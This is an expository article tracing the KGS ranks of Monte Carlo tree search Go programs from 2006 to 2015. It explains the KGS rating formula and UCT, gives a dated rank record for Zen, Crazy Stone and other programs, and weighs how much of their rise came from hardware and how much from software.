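# The KGS ranks of Monte Carlo Go programs, 2006–2015

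## Go ranks, the KGS server and Monte Carlo programs

Go is a board game for two players, Black and White, who take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. KGS is an internet server where people, mostly amateurs, play Go. It computes a rank for regular players from their results, and it ranks programs in the same way. Between 2006 and 2015, new programs using a method called Monte Carlo tree search rose from the kyu grades of ordinary club players to about 5 or 6 dan, a level that few amateurs reach. Their ranks over time show how fast computer Go improved in those years.

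### Kyu, dan and stones

KGS ranks improve from 30 kyu, where beginners start, to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 9 dan, the highest amateur grade. Professional Go organisations award their own dan grades, 1p to 9p, which KGS displays but does not compute. The professional steps are much smaller than the amateur ones. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, a web page that charts matches between people and programs, counts each professional step as a third of a stone.

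A "stone" in this sense is a unit of strength based on the handicap. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so in an even game White receives 6.5 or 7.5 points of compensation, known as komi. A stronger White can give up the komi, and if the gap is wider, Black also begins with two or more stones on the board. *Estimating the Handicap Effect in the Go Game* (Mori, 2016) sets out the default rules on KGS, which tie the handicap to the players' ranks. For players one rank apart, komi drops to half a point, which serves only to avoid draws. Players two ranks apart use two handicap stones, players three ranks apart use three, and so on. KGS's help page *Rating System* gives the example of a 2 dan against a 3 kyu. They are four ranks apart, because 1 kyu and 1 dan are adjacent, so four stones should give them a good game. By the same count, a program that rises from 2 kyu to 2 dan has gained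 three stones.

Mori used 895,050 rated KGS games from March 2013 to May 2014 to measure how much handicaps affect results. People use handicaps when their strengths differ, so simply comparing games with and without a handicap would be misleading. Mori therefore compared games on either side of a rank boundary. For example, a 1 dan plays an even game against the weakest 1 dans but gives up komi against the strongest 1 kyus, who are almost identical in strength. One further step of handicap typically lowered White's chance of winning by about 30 percentage points. Removing komi lowered it by 25 to 30 points, and going from there to two stones lowered it by another 30 to 45. The smaller effect of removing komi fits the common view that moving first without komi is worth only about half a stone. White still won more than half of the games at large handicaps, so treating a rank gap as a number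 of stones is safest when the gap is small.

### How KGS turns results into a rank

The starting point in KGS's *Rating System Math* is a formula for the chance that player A beats player B in an even game:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (rank of B − rank of A)))

Ranks here are numbers on a continuous scale, with one unit per grade. When two players have the same rank, the exponent is zero and each has a one-half chance of winning. The constant k sets how much a difference of one rank affects the chance of winning, and it varies with the strength of the players.

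KGS's explanation of the formula gives no values for k, but they can be calculated from figures in *Elo Win Probability Calculator* (Labelle, 2016), which cites a description entitled "KGS Rating Math". The figures are in Elo, a rating scale on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of games. One stone is worth 148 points from 30 kyu to 5 kyu, and 226 from 2 dan upwards. Multiplying by ln 10 and dividing by 400 converts these to k ≈ 0.85 and k ≈ 1.30. The stronger of two players one rank apart therefore wins 1 / (1 + e^−0.85), or 70%, of even games in the lower range, and 1 / (1 + e^−1.30), or 79%, in the upper range.

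| Level | Elo per stone | k | Stronger player wins, one rank apart | Two ranks apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 kyu to 5 kyu | 148 | 0.85 | 70% | 85% |
| 2 dan and above | 226 | 1.30 | 79% | 93% |

These are the server's working assumptions, and measurements only partly agree with them. Mori's data allow a rough check. Just below a rank boundary, White is on average half a rank stronger than Black, and one more stone should leave White half a rank weaker. White's chance of winning should then fall by about 31 points if k is 1.30, the dan value, and by about 21 if k is 0.85. The measured fall was 30 points, close to the prediction for dan players. But Labelle derived only 153 Elo per stone for players of 2 to 6 dan from handicap results in DeepMind's paper on its program AlphaGo, which would mean a win rate of about 71% for a player one stone stronger. A dan player who improves by one stone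 should therefore win between about seven and eight games in ten against their former self.

To account for handicaps, the formula lowers White's rank by one for every stone given and adjusts it further for each point of unusual komi. A 2 dan who gives four stones to a 3 kyu counts as a 3 kyu, so the expected result is 50%. KGS acknowledges that the relationship is probably not linear beyond a few stones. The rating system excludes games with more than six handicap stones and all games on smaller boards.

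The server rates a player by finding the rank that makes the player's actual results most probable. Suppose a player has won three of four even games against steady 3 dans. If p is the chance of winning one such game, the chance of that record is proportional to p³(1 − p), which is largest at p = 3/4. With k at 1.30, the formula gives 3/4 when the player is ln 3 / 1.30, or about 0.84 of a rank, above the opponents, which makes the player nearly a 4 dan. The opponents' ranks are estimates too, so the server does the same calculation for every player and keeps repeating the process as new games arrive.

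When the server calculates a player's rank, it weights each game by its age and by how certain the opponent's rank is, and it drops games after 180 days. In moboy78's (2014) forum thread *value of rated games*, another KGS user put the half-life of a game at 15 days for weaker players and 45 days for stronger ones. If someone plays at a steady rate, a 45-day half-life puts about 40% of the total weight on games from the last month and 80% on games from the last three months. A new player's rank has a question mark, usually until the player has two wins and two losses against opponents with solid ranks.

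All of this determines only the differences between players' ranks. To set the overall level, KGS chooses regular players with stable ranks as anchors and shifts everyone's rank by the same amount, so that the anchors' average rank matches the average assigned to them. According to KGS's *Anchors*, the list of these players was once public, but they began playing fewer rated games and saving them for their best days, so KGS now keeps it secret. The scale is not tied to any national ranking.

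The programmer who built the ranking system, wms, tuned it by testing how well it predicted game results. In *Oddities in KGS ranking system*, wms explained in 2011 how the test worked: hold back the last month of games, compute ranks from the rest, and add up the logarithms of the probabilities those ranks gave to the actual results. wms also scored handicap games separately, wanting the ranks to yield fair handicaps. One variant allowed each player to improve at a steady rate, but it predicted no better and ran more slowly, so wms dropped it. The formula therefore treats a player's strength as constant over the whole window, which is a questionable assumption for a program whose author may replace it overnight.

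### Why programs stalled before 2006

Chess programs look ahead through moves and replies and then score the positions they reach with an evaluation function, which can start from a simple count of pieces. In Go, both the search and the scoring failed. A player may have up to 361 legal moves, and the effect of a move may appear only 50 or 100 moves later. No one found a good way to score an unfinished position either. Gelly and Silver (2011), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go*, recount that counts of material or of available moves are almost useless in Go, and that programmers spent years entering thousands of patterns by hand instead. Many Faces of Go combined its patterns with local searches to decide whether groups of stones would live or die. GNU Go ran specialised searches for captures and connections.

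Thirty years of this produced programs that played, at best, at the level of a weak amateur. At the end of 1997 Handtalk, then the leading program, played three Taiwanese trainee professionals, each of whom gave it an eleven-stone handicap, and won two of the three games. If the trainees were about 6 dan, Handtalk was about 6 kyu.

According to *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, extra processor power had little effect on the strength of Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, while chess programs used it to search ever deeper. Searching deeper helps little if the program misjudges the positions it reaches.

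### Monte Carlo tree search

A Monte Carlo program plays the game out from a position to the end with quick, more or less random moves, then applies the rules to determine who won. This way it avoids having to judge unfinished positions. Each simulated game is called a playout. One playout gives almost no information about the position, but the share of wins over many playouts is an estimate of how good it is.

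Simple averaging of random playouts was not enough on its own. Gobble, the first Monte Carlo Go program, reached an estimated 25 kyu. Later programs did better, but simple averaging tends to overrate a move that wins unless the opponent finds the one correct reply. Random opponents usually miss that reply, so the move scores well, and further playouts only reinforce the error.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) fixes this by recording what happened after each reply. The program keeps a tree of positions, starting from the one on the board, and stores the number of visits and the share of wins for every move in it. Each simulation has four stages.

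1. Selection. Starting at the root, the program follows the most promising move at each position until it leaves the stored tree.
2. Expansion. It adds the first new position to the tree.
3. Playout. It finishes the game from there with quick moves.
4. Update. It goes back along the path, adds one to each visit count and adjusts each average to include the new result.

When time runs out, the program can simply play the move with the highest average.

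Selection is the delicate part. A program that always followed the best average so far might abandon a good move after one or two unlucky playouts. The usual remedy is a rule called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which adds a bonus for moves that the program has seldom tried:

score = Q + c × √(ln N / n)

Q is the share of visits to the move that led to a win for the player to move, n is the number of those visits, N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores.

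Suppose a position has 100 visits and two candidate moves, and c is 0.5. Move A has won 48 of 80 playouts, so its Q is 0.60 and its bonus is 0.5 × √(4.61/80) = 0.12. Move B has won 11 of 20, so its Q is 0.55 and its bonus is 0.5 × √(4.61/20) = 0.24. A scores 0.72 and B scores 0.79, so the program tries B, although A has the better record. If B loses that playout, its average drops to 11/21, or 0.52, and its score to 0.76, which is still higher than A's. After three losses in a row, B scores 0.70 and the program returns to A. If B had won those playouts instead, the program would have kept visiting it.

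More playouts improve play in two ways. First, they make win-rate estimates more precise. With 100 playouts, the typical error in a win rate near one half is about 5 percentage points; with 10,000 it is half a point, so the program can distinguish moves of nearly equal value. Second, as visits accumulate, the search increasingly selects the correct reply to a tempting bad move, and the bad move's average falls towards its true value. Gelly and Silver cite a proof that under UCT the probability of choosing a wrong move goes to zero as the number of simulations grows without limit. The proof does not give the number of simulations needed on a full-sized board, and the gain per doubling has to be measured.

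The work also divides well among processors. Once a playout has a starting position, it doesn't depend on other playouts, and processors can combine their results by adding up wins and visits. This loses some efficiency because a processor may select its next move before the others' results arrive, but programmers after 2006 could still make use of more machines.

### Crazy Stone, MoGo, Fuego and Zen

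Rémi Coulom's Crazy Stone was the first Go program to use Monte Carlo tree search, and in 2006 it won the 9×9 tournament at the Computer Olympiad, a regular competition for game-playing programs. In a later version, Coulom replaced hand-set preferences in the playouts with weights learned from human games. The method treats each human move as a contest in which the pattern the player chose beats all those the player passed over. A larger set of 17,000 patterns guided the order in which the search added new moves.

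MoGo, also from 2006, was developed by Yizao Wang, Sylvain Gelly and colleagues in France. Wang and Gelly's *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go* presents it as the first Go program to use UCT. After each opposing move in a playout, the program first tried to save any of its stones in danger of immediate capture, then looked for a simple local pattern next to that move, then for a capture, and moved at random only if it found none of these. MoGo's developers later added rapid action value estimation (RAVE), which values a move using the results of all simulations in which the player made it, whether immediately or later. This gives a rough value after a handful of playouts, and the program relies on it less as direct evidence builds up. In *Modification of UCT with Patterns in Monte-Carlo Go*, the team first claimed top-level play for MoGo on 9×9 and 13×13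 boards, neither of which counts towards a KGS rank.

Markus Enzenberger created Fuego at the University of Alberta, where Martin Müller led the team. The program entered its first Olympiad in 2008. Müller (2009) reports in *Fuego at the Computer Olympiad in Pamplona 2009* that two IBM researchers contributed a version for the next Olympiad that ran on a cluster of eight machines with eight cores each. On the large board, the team also used knowledge from Explorer, an older classical program, to discard poor moves from the search.

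Fuego finished second in the 19×19 event that year, behind Zen, which lost one of its ten games. A programmer known as Yamato wrote Zen and kept the code private, so its techniques are harder to document than those of the other three. On KGS, Zen played as Zen19 and under several related account names.

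## The ranks the programs reached from 2006 to 2015

A page on Sensei's Library, a Go wiki, is the closest thing to an official list of the programs' ranks. It gives the dates when some programs reached a new rank on KGS and kept it for at least 20 rated games in a row. A rank kept that long is a held rank, while a program that lost the rank sooner only touched it.

The distinction matters because a program near the boundary between two ranks will cross it whenever it has a lucky run. In the spring of 2011 Crazy Stone, playing under the account name "bonobot", reached 5 dan, left the server after a few days and drifted back to 4 dan. The forum user yoyoma, who followed the programs' ranks for years, described this in the thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (2011). A program can play twenty games quickly, though, since it can play all day. In March 2012 Zen19D's total of rated games at 6 dan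 rose from 14 to 58 in less than two days.

### The dated record

There is little evidence of the programs' ranks before 2009. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) charts the KGS ranks that programs held when they entered the server's computer tournaments from 2005 to 2008. Most were kyu ranks, but the charts do not label the lines with the programs' names. Tournament reports from the time describe play more often than rank. According to the report on the *Twenty-fifth KGS Computer Go Tournament*, from the spring of 2007, Crazy Stone was playing noticeably better than before, and Rémi Coulom confirmed a recent improvement, but the report gives no rank.

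The report on the *Forty-sixth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2009), held in April of that year, gives the earliest firm date for a named program. Zen had started playing on KGS on 26 March and had quickly reached 1 dan. Fuego had the second-highest rank in the field, 2 kyu, so CzechBot, an unofficial build of MoGo run by the programmer Petr Baudiš, was at best 2 kyu, if it had a rank at all. CzechBot nevertheless won the tournament and beat Zen in both their games.

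Two undated KGS tournament pages list CzechBot, one at 2 kyu and the other at 1 kyu. The second also lists Zen19 at 3 dan, which suggests a date around 2010. According to yoyoma (2010), in *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!*, Zen19 was the first program to hold 1 dan. If so, no version of MoGo, Crazy Stone or Fuego held a dan rank before the spring of 2009.

| Date | Program | Account | Rank | Held or touched |
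|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Fuego | Fuego | 2 kyu | Rank at tournament entry |
| March–April 2009 | Zen | Zen19 | 1 dan | Held; date is when Zen first reached it |
| Before August 2010 | Zen | Zen19 | 2 dan | Held |
| August 2010 | Zen | Zen19 | 3 dan | Held |
| August 2010 | Zen | Zen19N | 1 kyu/1 dan | On the boundary |
| Spring 2011 | Crazy Stone | bonobot | 5 dan | Touched, then 4 dan |
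| June 2011 | Zen | Zen19D | 5 dan | Held |
| January 2012 | Zen | Zen19S | 5 dan | Unclear |
| January 2012 | Crazy Stone | Unclear | 5 dan | Unclear |
| March 2012 | Zen | Zen19N | 5 dan | Unclear |
| March 2012 | Zen | Zen19D | 6 dan | Held |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Unclear | 6 dan | Unclear |
| January 2016 | Zen | Zen19X | 7 dan | Touched |

The two dates for Crazy Stone reaching 5 dan are more than half a year apart, but both could be right. Bonobot lost the rank within days, so the later date may be when it regained the rank and kept it longer. The discrepancy matters little for tracking the strongest programs' progress, because Zen was already holding 5 dan by June 2011.

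Zen19D's 6 dan is the best documented of the high ranks. *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (yoyoma, 2012) gives a first count of 7 wins in 14 rated games and a second of 36 wins in 58 games (62%). With fair handicaps, a true 6 dan would have won about half of these games, and a true 5 dan about 21%. Chance typically shifts the win rate by about 6 percentage points over 58 games, so the result fits a program that was at least 6 dan under those conditions.

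Zen's slower accounts reached 5 dan later. Zen19S did so in January 2012, seven months after Zen19D. Zen19N was on the boundary between 1 kyu and 1 dan in August 2010 and had reached 5 dan by March 2012, when it was the weakest of the Zen accounts.

### How Grace arrived at one stone a year

Go programs gained about one stone a year, according to the usual summary of this record. That figure comes from Grace's report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on the pace of progress in six areas of algorithms. For Go, Grace used three sets of KGS ranks.

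Grace traced the rank of a single account, Zen19, from 2009 to 2013. Whenever Zen19 played in a tournament, KGS recorded its current rank, which depended on all its rated games, not just those in the tournament. Grace averaged these ranks by month, added some readings from archived copies of the account's rating history, and found that Zen19 improved by close to one dan a year.

The second set covered all the programs that entered KGS tournaments, but it has two weaknesses as a measure of the best programs. Many entrants, including some of the strongest, had no rank, apparently because they had played too few rated games. The two undated tournament pages that list CzechBot show no rank for the winners, ManyFaces2 and Zen9. Grace's chart for 2009 to 2013 also leaves out every program that never reached a dan rank, which favours programs that improved.

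The third dataset was the list of held ranks on Sensei's Library. Grace plotted it from 2007 to 2012 and again found an improvement of about a stone a year. Grace treated this as a check on the method, since whoever compiled the list had probably extracted the ranks from KGS in a different way. It is less useful as a check on the trend, because all three datasets come from KGS and Zen set most of the records after 2009.

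Grace extended the estimate back over three decades, using evidence from before programs had KGS ranks. Until 2000, the winner of the Ing Cup, a yearly tournament for Go programs, played young trainee professionals for prizes that grew as the handicap shrank. The smallest handicap at which a program had won fell by slightly less than one stone a year on average. This record fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year and stayed the same over another three years. Some of that unevenness came from the contest rules, because the organisers lowered the handicap two stones at a time.

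### How the dates change the rate

Zen19 held 3 dan on 10 August 2010, and Zen19D held 6 dan on 14 March 2012. That is three ranks in 19 months, or 1.9 a year, almost twice Grace's figure. Zen19X did not reach 7 dan until 28 January 2016, three years and ten and a half months later, which is a rate of 0.26 ranks a year.

| Record | Period | Change in rank | Years | Ranks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
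| Best Zen account | April 2009 – August 2010 | 1 dan to 3 dan | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Best Zen account | August 2010 – March 2012 | 3 dan to 6 dan | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Best Zen account | April 2009 – March 2012 | 1 dan to 6 dan | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Best Zen account | April 2009 – December 2013 | 1 dan to 6 dan | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Best Zen account | March 2012 – January 2016 | 6 dan to 7 dan | 3.9 | 0.26 |
| Best Zen account | April 2009 – January 2016 | 1 dan to 7 dan | 6.8 | 0.9 |
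| Zen19N only | August 2010 – March 2012 | 1 dan to 5 dan | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Crazy Stone | January 2012 – March 2014 | 5 dan to 6 dan | 2.2 | 0.5 |

Programs gained roughly one stone a year on average over the whole period from 2009, but they climbed much faster than that until March 2012 and much more slowly afterwards. In early 2012 the average stood at 1.7 ranks a year. By December 2013, when Grace's report appeared, it had fallen to 1.1 because no program had reached a new top rank for 21 months.

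The end date also affects Zen's average gain. If the record stops on 31 December 2015, Zen gained five ranks in the 6.75 years after April 2009, or 0.74 a year, and none after March 2012. A single promotion four weeks later raises the average since April 2009 to 0.88 ranks a year.

Whole-number ranks also hide progress within a rank. A week after Zen19 reached 3 dan, another forum user pointed out that its KGS rating was already halfway to 4 dan. Starting from 3.5 instead of 3 reduces its gain by March 2012 from three ranks to two and a half, and its rate of improvement from 1.9 to 1.6 ranks a year. Zen could likewise have improved by most of a rank between 2012 and 2015 without a change in its displayed rank.

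The choice of account has a larger effect. The best-account series switches from Zen19 to Zen19D, which ran on a cluster of six PCs, so its gains combine the effects of better software and more hardware. Following one account avoids that switch, but the account's hardware may still have changed. It also does not always give a lower figure, since Zen19N gained four ranks in 19 months. Grace's Zen19 series leaves out Zen19D's promotions, which is another reason it shows a slower climb before 2012 than the best-account series.

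### Forecasts made on the way up

In 2011, while the ranks were rising quickly, Hiroshi Yamashita, the programmer of the Go program Aya, extrapolated the trend and predicted that programs would overtake the best human players in four years. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), Miles Brundage judged the prediction to be one year off.

Extrapolating from Zen's rank gives a similar date. Zen held 5 dan in June 2011, so at one stone a year it would have reached 9 dan in June 2015. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* treats a 9 dan amateur as equal to a 9p professional. The actual top rank in June 2015 was 6 dan, three stones short. Yamashita's date was still nearly right because DeepMind's AlphaGo, which used neural networks and far more hardware, then exceeded the trend.

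As Brundage noted, someone who repeated the forecast a year before AlphaGo's first victory became public would probably have revised the date. By January 2015, the programs had gained five ranks in the 5.75 years since April 2009, or 0.87 a year. At that rate, the remaining three ranks would have taken until the middle of 2018, so the additional data would have made the forecast less accurate.

When Zen19D reached 5 dan in June 2011, yoyoma polled forum users in the thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS* on how long it would take a program to reach a consistent 6 dan. Of 30 voters, 4 chose between three and six months, and 15 correctly chose between six months and a year. It took nine and a half months.

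In March 2012 yoyoma asked the same question about 7 dan. Of the 27 voters, 22 expected it within two years, including 11 who said within one. Two chose two to three years, and the correct answer, three to five years, got no votes. Two voters said more than five years, and one said they would quit Go first.

In the discussion beside the poll, one participant remarked that even two years would be a major slowdown. The same participant recalled that a few years earlier many had expected programs to jump into the dan ranks and then stall, but they had not stalled. Another used the lag between Zen's fast and slow accounts to project that a slow account would reach 7 dan by September 2012. yoyoma, who expected a little more than a year, was surprised that so few people had voted for the longer intervals and admitted to growing doubts as the levels rose. Perhaps people who had wrongly predicted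 a stall were reluctant to predict one again.

### The slowdown and the arrival of neural networks

No program rose above 6 dan for almost four years after March 2012, though Crazy Stone caught up to that rank in March 2014.

On KGS, a stone is worth 226 Elo at every level from 2 dan upwards, so the way KGS defines its ranks does not alone explain the slowdown. The programs gained about 430 Elo a year as they climbed from 3 to 6 dan, but only about 58 Elo a year from 6 to 7 dan.

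Handicap matches outside KGS also suggest that progress had slowed, though there were very few games. Each spring the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo held a tournament for programs, after which the top two each played a 9p professional. The page *Densei matches* shows that in March 2013 Crazy Stone and Zen each took four stones against Yoshio Ishida. Crazy Stone won by 2.5 points and Zen lost. In 2014 the two programs again took four stones, and again one won and the other lost. A gain of a full stone could easily go unnoticed in four games, but these results give no sign that programs were still improving as fast as they had from 2010 to 2012.

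It is less clear why progress slowed. In the 2012 thread, one participant thought that further gains would depend on another breakthrough to deal with the programs' remaining weaknesses. Another doubted that small improvements to Monte Carlo tree search could continue for long, citing a professional's move whose value became visible only after a sequence of 21 moves. A search that spreads its playouts over many candidate moves can easily miss a line that long. It is plausible that the method was nearing its limits, but this was a guess made before the slowdown, and no one tested it against Zen's or Crazy Stone's games. Alternatively, the change from Zen19 to the Zen19D cluster may have given a one-time boost that made the earlier climb look faster than the software alone could sustain.

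The evidence about what ended the slowdown is better. According to *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, programmers began to consider deep convolutional neural networks late in 2014, and these proved very effective. Such a network can learn from game records to predict which moves a strong player would choose, and the search can then concentrate on those moves. Facebook's program darkfmcts3 combined such a network with Monte Carlo tree search. By early 2016 it was a solid 5 dan, which Brundage put at two to three dan above its level a few months earlier. This rise was faster than any in Zen's record, although darkfmcts3 started from a lower rank and was catching up with programs already at 5 or 6 dan.

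Zen19X then reached 7 dan in January 2016. Brundage writes that a new, experimental version of Zen briefly reached that rank, "reportedly due to the incorporation of neural networks". This explanation is second-hand, and because Yamato kept Zen's code private, no one outside the project could measure how much the networks contributed. The timing supports it, as does the progress of a later account, Zen19K, which reached 8 dan in fast games. According to the forum thread *Zen19K 8d*, it now had a "Value Net", a network trained to estimate who is winning from the board position.

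## How much of the climb came from hardware

Zen19D was running on six PCs when it reached 5 dan in June 2011, so part of Zen's rise came from extra machines. The size of that part depends on how many stones a program gains each time its computing power doubles, and on how many times that power doubled.

### The machines behind the ranks

Zen rose from 5 to 7 dan without using more processor cores. Yamato and Hideki Katoh, as team DeepZen, ran Zen19D on 26 cores by linking one six-core and five four-core PCs over an ordinary local network. These details come from the account's page, which a participant copied into the thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS*. Zen19X, the account that touched 7 dan in January 2016, ran on a single 24-core server, according to posts in yoyoma's 2012 thread. Multiplying cores by clock speed gives about 86 gigahertz for Zen19D and 74 for Zen19X. Zen19X was probably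 still the more powerful of the two, because its newer cores did more work per cycle and shared one memory.

MoGo's developers got their best results on an 800-node system, but the MoGo build that people met on KGS ran on much weaker hardware. According to the report on the *Forty-fourth KGS Computer Go Tournament*, CzechBot ran on a dual processor and lost to a copy of Many Faces of Go with 24 times its total processing power.

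Rémi Coulom wrote in Laskos's forum thread *Go questions* that Crazy Stone had no cluster version, but that on one machine it made almost full use of up to 24 cores on the large board. He did not know what KGS rank it would hold on a single core.

The clearest comparison comes from Pachi, an open-source program by Jean-loup Gailly and Petr Baudiš, who also ran CzechBot. *PACHI* (Baudiš and Gailly, 2012) gives the program's KGS rank on two very different machines.

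| Program | Hardware | KGS rank |
|---|---|---|
| MoGo (CzechBot) | Dual processor | 1 to 2 kyu |
| Pachi | One PC, 8 threads | 1 dan |
| Pachi | 64 machines, 22 threads each | 3 dan |
| Zen19D | Six PCs, 26 cores | 5 dan (June 2011) |
| Zen19X | One server, 24 cores | 7 dan (January 2016) |

Pachi held 3 dan using 1,408 threads at about the time Zen held 5 dan on 26 cores. A core runs one or two threads, or streams of computation, so Zen used a small fraction of Pachi's hardware. Zen19D's fast time settings may account for one of the two ranks between them, but only Zen's software can explain why it was stronger on less hardware.

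### What a doubling gains against other programs

In 2008 the programmer Don Dailey ran a large tournament between versions of MoGo and a weaker program, FatMan, on the 9×9 board. Each version used twice as many playouts per move as the one below it. According to Grace, the lowest level gave MoGo 64 playouts and FatMan 1,024, which made them about equally strong. Grace reports that each doubling added around 100 Elo, with the gain shrinking as playouts increased.

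MoGo's gain per doubling fell steeply at higher levels. Its rating rose from 688 at level 1 to 2,470 at level 10, or 198 points per doubling. In *Computer are strong?!*, topazg lists the levels above that, from about 65,000 playouts a move to 4.2 million. MoGo gained 82 points per doubling over those six doublings, and only 67 over the last three. topazg counted roughly 100 Elo as one stone and concluded that a doubling was worth about a stone at normal playing speeds. At KGS's 226 Elo per dan-level stone, a gain of 82 points is worth less than half a stone.

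Coulom suspected that these ratings were inflated because the programs had mostly played related programs. Dailey tested this by having MoGo play only GNU Go, with 500 games at most levels. McIntyre (2008) forwarded the results to GNU Go's developers in *Is Rémi correct?*. Between levels 5 and 10, MoGo gained 101 Elo per doubling against GNU Go, compared with 144 in the main study. Dailey had expected some discrepancy but was surprised by its size. The rating at the top of the range is uncertain because MoGo was winning 95% of its games there, so a few losses would shift it considerably.

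A likely reason for the inflation is that two versions of one program have the same weaknesses. The version with more playouts searches a little further than the other, but neither exploits the mistakes that both make.

Baudiš and Gailly tested Pachi against Fuego on a 19×19 board. They fixed Fuego at 550,000 playouts a move and raised Pachi's from about 16,000 to 8 million. They played 5,000 games at most settings. Pachi was about three stones stronger than Fuego when both had ample time, so it took White and gave Fuego 22.5 or 50.5 points to keep the games close enough to measure. Doubling Pachi's playouts gained it about 100 Elo in the middle of the range, where the two programs had equal resources, and about 50 at the top, with no sign of a plateau.

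The gain from extra hardware can look much larger in self-play than against a different program. Going from one core to two gained Pachi 380 Elo against its own one-core version and 150 against Fuego.

On one machine, Pachi was as strong with 22 cores as with a single core given 21.7 times as long, so it lost almost nothing by dividing the work. Dividing the work across a cluster was much less efficient. Going from 2 machines to 64 added 200 Elo, or 40 per doubling, and 128 machines did no better than 64 against Fuego. In *Pachi*, the slides for their conference talk, Baudiš and Gailly (2011) give 200 Elo as the most that extra machines could add.

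Communication between machines limited the gain from adding more of them. Cores in one machine all read and update the same search tree. Pachi's separate machines each grew their own tree and exchanged results over an ordinary network. They did best when they shared statistics only for the immediate candidate moves, so each machine had to rediscover replies that the others had already examined. MoGo's developers had the same problem. According to *Parallel algorithms*, a 2008 mailing-list thread, a parallel version of MoGo won 73% of its 9×9 games against one machine and 51% against sixteen, so going from one machine to sixteen added only about 165 Elo. A faster network helped, particularly on the large board.

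### From Elo to stones

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected historical games between programs and people, estimated each program's rating from its opponent's rank and the handicap, and compared the ratings with the computing power used. Across 104 observations since 1990, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rating 246 Elo points higher.

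A factor of ten is 3.32 doublings, so the gain is 74 Elo points per doubling. A lead of 74 Elo means winning 60.5% of even games. Under the KGS formula with k at 1.30, a player who wins that often is ln(0.605/0.395) / 1.30, or 0.33 of a rank, above the opponent. If computing power doubles every two years, hardware contributes 0.16 stones a year.

That calculation probably understates the result of Thompson and colleagues, who converted ranks to ratings with the European Go Federation's scale rather than ordinary Elo. The scale places amateur ranks 100 points apart, so 74 points is 0.74 of a rank, more than twice what the calculation gave.

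The 246 points include some of the effect of better software, because software improved over the same decades and the regression used computing power alone. When Thompson and colleagues related changes in rating to changes in computing power, the figure fell to 209. Computing power explained 49% of the variation in ratings in the main analysis and 24% in this one. The 49% measures how closely the ratings follow computing power, not the share of progress that hardware caused.

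KGS ranks allow a more direct estimate of the gain from hardware. Pachi gained two ranks when its threads rose from 8 to 1,408, which is about seven and a half doublings, or 0.27 of a rank per doubling. A participant in topazg's thread said that Many Faces of Go was supposed to be 1 dan on an ordinary two-core PC and was 2 dan on KGS with about six times the power. If the 1 dan figure was also a KGS rank, the gain was 0.39 of a rank per doubling.

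| Evidence | Elo per doubling | Stones per doubling | Stones a year, doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachi against Fuego, middle of range | 100 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Pachi against Fuego, top of range | 50 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Pachi, from 2 to 64 machines | 40 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Thompson and colleagues, as Elo | 74 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Thompson and colleagues, as European points | – | 0.74 | 0.37 |
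| Pachi's KGS ranks | – | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Many Faces of Go's ranks | – | 0.39 | 0.19 |

The first three rows assume that Elo gained against a program carries over to people, which Coulom doubted. In Coulom's experience, a gain against another Monte Carlo program was worth about half as much against a classical program such as GNU Go, and perhaps less against people. Crazy Stone sometimes gained 100 Elo in tests but hardly improved on KGS. Coulom also guessed that a Crazy Stone a million times faster would still lose to professionals, who were then giving programs a handicap of about five stones. A millionfold speedup is about twenty doublings, and at 100 Elo each, eleven or twelve would have closed a five-stone gap, so Coulom must have expected the gains against people to shrink.

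Pachi's results support some of this caution. Against Fuego, one handicap stone was worth only 70 Elo, and by that measure the cluster was three stones stronger than a single machine, but on KGS the cluster was two ranks above a smaller PC.

Doubling every two years is also an assumption, and the strongest programs' hardware grew faster than that. If Zen began in 2009 on one four-core PC, the move to Zen19D's 26 cores was 2.7 doublings. At the rates in the table, those doublings would be worth between half a stone and two stones, most likely about one. Zen gained five ranks from April 2009 to March 2012, so better software would account for most of the climb.

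Grace gave hardware a larger share, around half of a longer-run gain of one stone a year. If each doubling of computing power adds 100 Elo, gaining half a dan-level stone a year requires a doubling about every eleven months. Computing power in Thompson and colleagues' records nearly doubled each year, which is close to that rate. But those records include machines such as the supercomputers that MoGo used for matches, and Zen19D and Zen19X show no such growth in computing power. Grace's figure also covers three decades, and in most of them programs were at kyu level, where a stone is worth fewer Elo points.

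### What better software added

MoGo's first months show how quickly software alone could improve a program. Gelly, Wang and colleagues (2006) report in *MoGo* that the program entered CGOS, a server where programs play each other on the 9×9 board, at 1650 Elo in July 2006 and reached 2200 in November. At 100 Elo per doubling of computing power, that 550-point gain would have required 45 times as much power. The developers may have changed machines in those four months, but it is very unlikely that they gained that much computing power.

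For the full-sized board, Baudiš and Gailly measured how much strength Pachi lost when they switched off one technique at a time.

| Technique removed | Elo lost, about 5,000 playouts a move | Elo lost, 250,000 playouts a move |
|---|---|---|
| Capture and escape moves in playouts | 563 | 949 |
| Small 3×3 patterns in playouts | 324 | 502 |
| Playout rules as a first guess in the tree | 234 | 228 |
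| Preference for moves near the last one | 66 | 121 |

The playout rules, which descend from MoGo's, matter most. Without them, a playout may let a group die that any player would save, and its result is then poor evidence about the position. Running more playouts doesn't correct an error that nearly all of them share. The losses in the table can't be added to get a total, because the techniques overlap and the authors had tuned the rest of the program around each of them.

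The two most valuable rules helped Pachi more when it had more playouts. The comparison is rough because Pachi played GNU Go in the first column and Fuego in the second. But it suggests that good software makes hardware more valuable, and if so, the credit can't be divided exactly between them.

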